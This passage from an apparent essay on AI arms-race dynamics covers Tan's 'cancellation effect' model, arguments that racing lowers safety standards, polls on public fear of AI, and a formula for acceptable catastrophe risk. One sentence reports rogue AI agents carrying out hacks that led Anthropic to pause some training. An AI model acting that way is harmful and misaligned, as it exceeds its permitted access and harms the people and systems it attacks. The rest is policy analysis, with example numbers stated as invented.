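Holding back is now the better choice if the rival also holds back. If the rival races, racing is still 2 points better, because the country bears the extra risk either way. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, though they find such certainty implausible. They add that a country can influence its rival through cooperation and deterrence, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

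Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race that is already under way. A simplified example shows the main result. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each country 2,000. The country that deploys can expect

$$0.9\times100-10-0.1\times2{,}000=-120$$

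This is an expected loss. But if the country waits and its rival deploys instead, it can expect −200, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe without a chance at the prize, so it deploys. Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change the decision, because it lowers both figures equally. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss. A planner who cared about both countries would count the catastrophe twice, and would be even less willing to deploy.

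The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If that is uncertain, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In this example, deploying is better only if there is more than a 60 percent chance that the rival would deploy anyway. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that chance has to be above 96 percent. A country that exaggerates its rival's determination, as Americans did during the missile gap, could run an enormous risk for no reason.

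Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. The models differ mainly in timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan assumes the race has begun. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the United States and China were yet racing to AGI. Progress since then makes Tan's assumption more plausible, but a rival developing AI quickly might still agree to slow down.

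Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. There is some evidence against this, since Anthropic paused some of its training in September 2026 after rogue AI agents carried out hacks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). One company's partial pause does not refute the model, but it shows that a small incident can affect at least one competitor.

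Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains. Sharing the gains seems more promising for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe and nobody could sue after extinction.

### Whether racing lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the idea of an arms race is already weakening safety standards, particularly for military AI. Governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, so companies and AI safety organizations have set their own standards. They use the supposed race with China to justify adopting AI faster and with weaker evidence that it is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse them of loosening the meaning of established engineering terms such as "safety case".

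Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the Cold War, when engineers developed strict limits despite a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, for example, recommended that nuclear power expose each person to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A 1.05 percent yearly chance of extinction is about 105 times that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not make this comparison, because they regard existential risks from AI as speculative and worry more about unreliable systems in weapons and infrastructure.

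Khlaaf and Myers West's history is somewhat selective. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations. For nuclear weapons, the military's 1957 analysts were willing to relax accident limits because of the Soviet threat, an example of the reasoning Khlaaf and Myers West criticize. This example makes their claim that racing lowers safety standards plausible, but the strict limits of the period do not show that governments resisted the temptation to lower them.

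AI companies have mostly not said what level of catastrophic risk they would accept. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", though never zero (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), but he did not say how small. Lifland doubts that slowing down in the United States alone could reduce the risks that far, because he thinks doing so would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

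### What the public would accept

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said it was at least somewhat likely to become impossible to control. But 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

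Using AI despite fearing it does not show that people accept the risk, just as a lack of street protests does not show that they accept the risk of nuclear war. A person who gives up chatbots loses something useful and has almost no effect on whether companies build more dangerous systems.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If people must understand a risk to accept it, these researchers' answers matter more than most, and they suggest that many well-informed people do not accept the current level of risk.

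None of these polls asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Answers to that question might not be reliable anyway. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds instead and gave some examples, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### The formula applied to AI

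The formula for the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war also works for AI:

$$p<r+\frac{qD+B}{W}$$

Here *p* is the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe if a country builds advanced AI, *r* is that chance if it holds back but others may not, and *q* is the yearly chance that a rival uses AI to dominate it. As before, *D* and *W* are the losses from domination and catastrophe, and *B* is the yearly benefit.

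Without a rival, only *B*/*W* remains, as with nuclear weapons. In a race, *r* and *q* return. If a rival would build equally dangerous AI anyway, *r* is equal to *p*, and building AI is worthwhile however bad the catastrophe would be, as long as it brings any benefit or protection. This is Tan's cancellation effect again. These examples use invented numbers to show how much each part matters:

| Situation | *r* | *q* | *D*/*W* | *B*/*W* | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
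|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rival far behind | 0.1% | 1% | 1/5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Close race | 1% | 5% | 1/5 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Close race, catastrophe ten times worse | 1% | 5% | 1/50 | 0.01% | 1.1% |

A risk of 1.05 percent a year is acceptable only in the two close races, and mostly because the rival is running a similar risk. But a country can affect *r*. Its progress gives rivals ideas to copy and models to steal, and its racing encourages them to race too. If holding back would cut *r* in the last example from 1 to 0.5 percent, the limit would fall to about 0.6 percent. An agreement to slow down could reduce both *r* and *q*.

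Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who must choose between a 10 percent chance of human extinction and a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If the leaders weigh each outcome by its probability, accepting the 10 percent chance makes sense only if losing the war would be at least a tenth as bad as extinction. Few defeats in history have been nearly that bad, although leaders in the middle of a war might disagree.

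AI differs most from nuclear weapons in *B*. Nuclear weapons offered little beyond deterrence and savings on conventional forces. Advanced AI might cure diseases, slow aging and make people much richer, so some risk could be worth taking even without a rival. If extinction would be as bad as losing 100 years of world income, counting only people alive today, then AI benefits worth 10 percent of world income each year would justify an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. A risk of 1.05 percent a year would require annual benefits worth slightly more than all of the world's current income.

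Medical benefits alone would not justify that risk on a yearly comparison. About 0.76 percent of the world's people die each year. Even if AI prevented all of those deaths, a 1.05 percent yearly risk of extinction would cause more deaths on average. The case against the risk is weaker if the risk ends after ten years and the benefits continue, since a person might reasonably take a one-time 10 percent risk for a much longer life.

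Without a rival, though, the alternative to building AI now is usually to build it later. Suppose a year's delay would lower the total risk of extinction from 10 to 9 percent. On the same assumptions, that reduction is worth a full year of world income, so the delay is worthwhile unless AI would have produced at least that much benefit during the year. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. The case is weaker if, as some supporters of racing argue, safety researchers can't make progress until they have more capable models to study, because a year's delay would then reduce the risk less.
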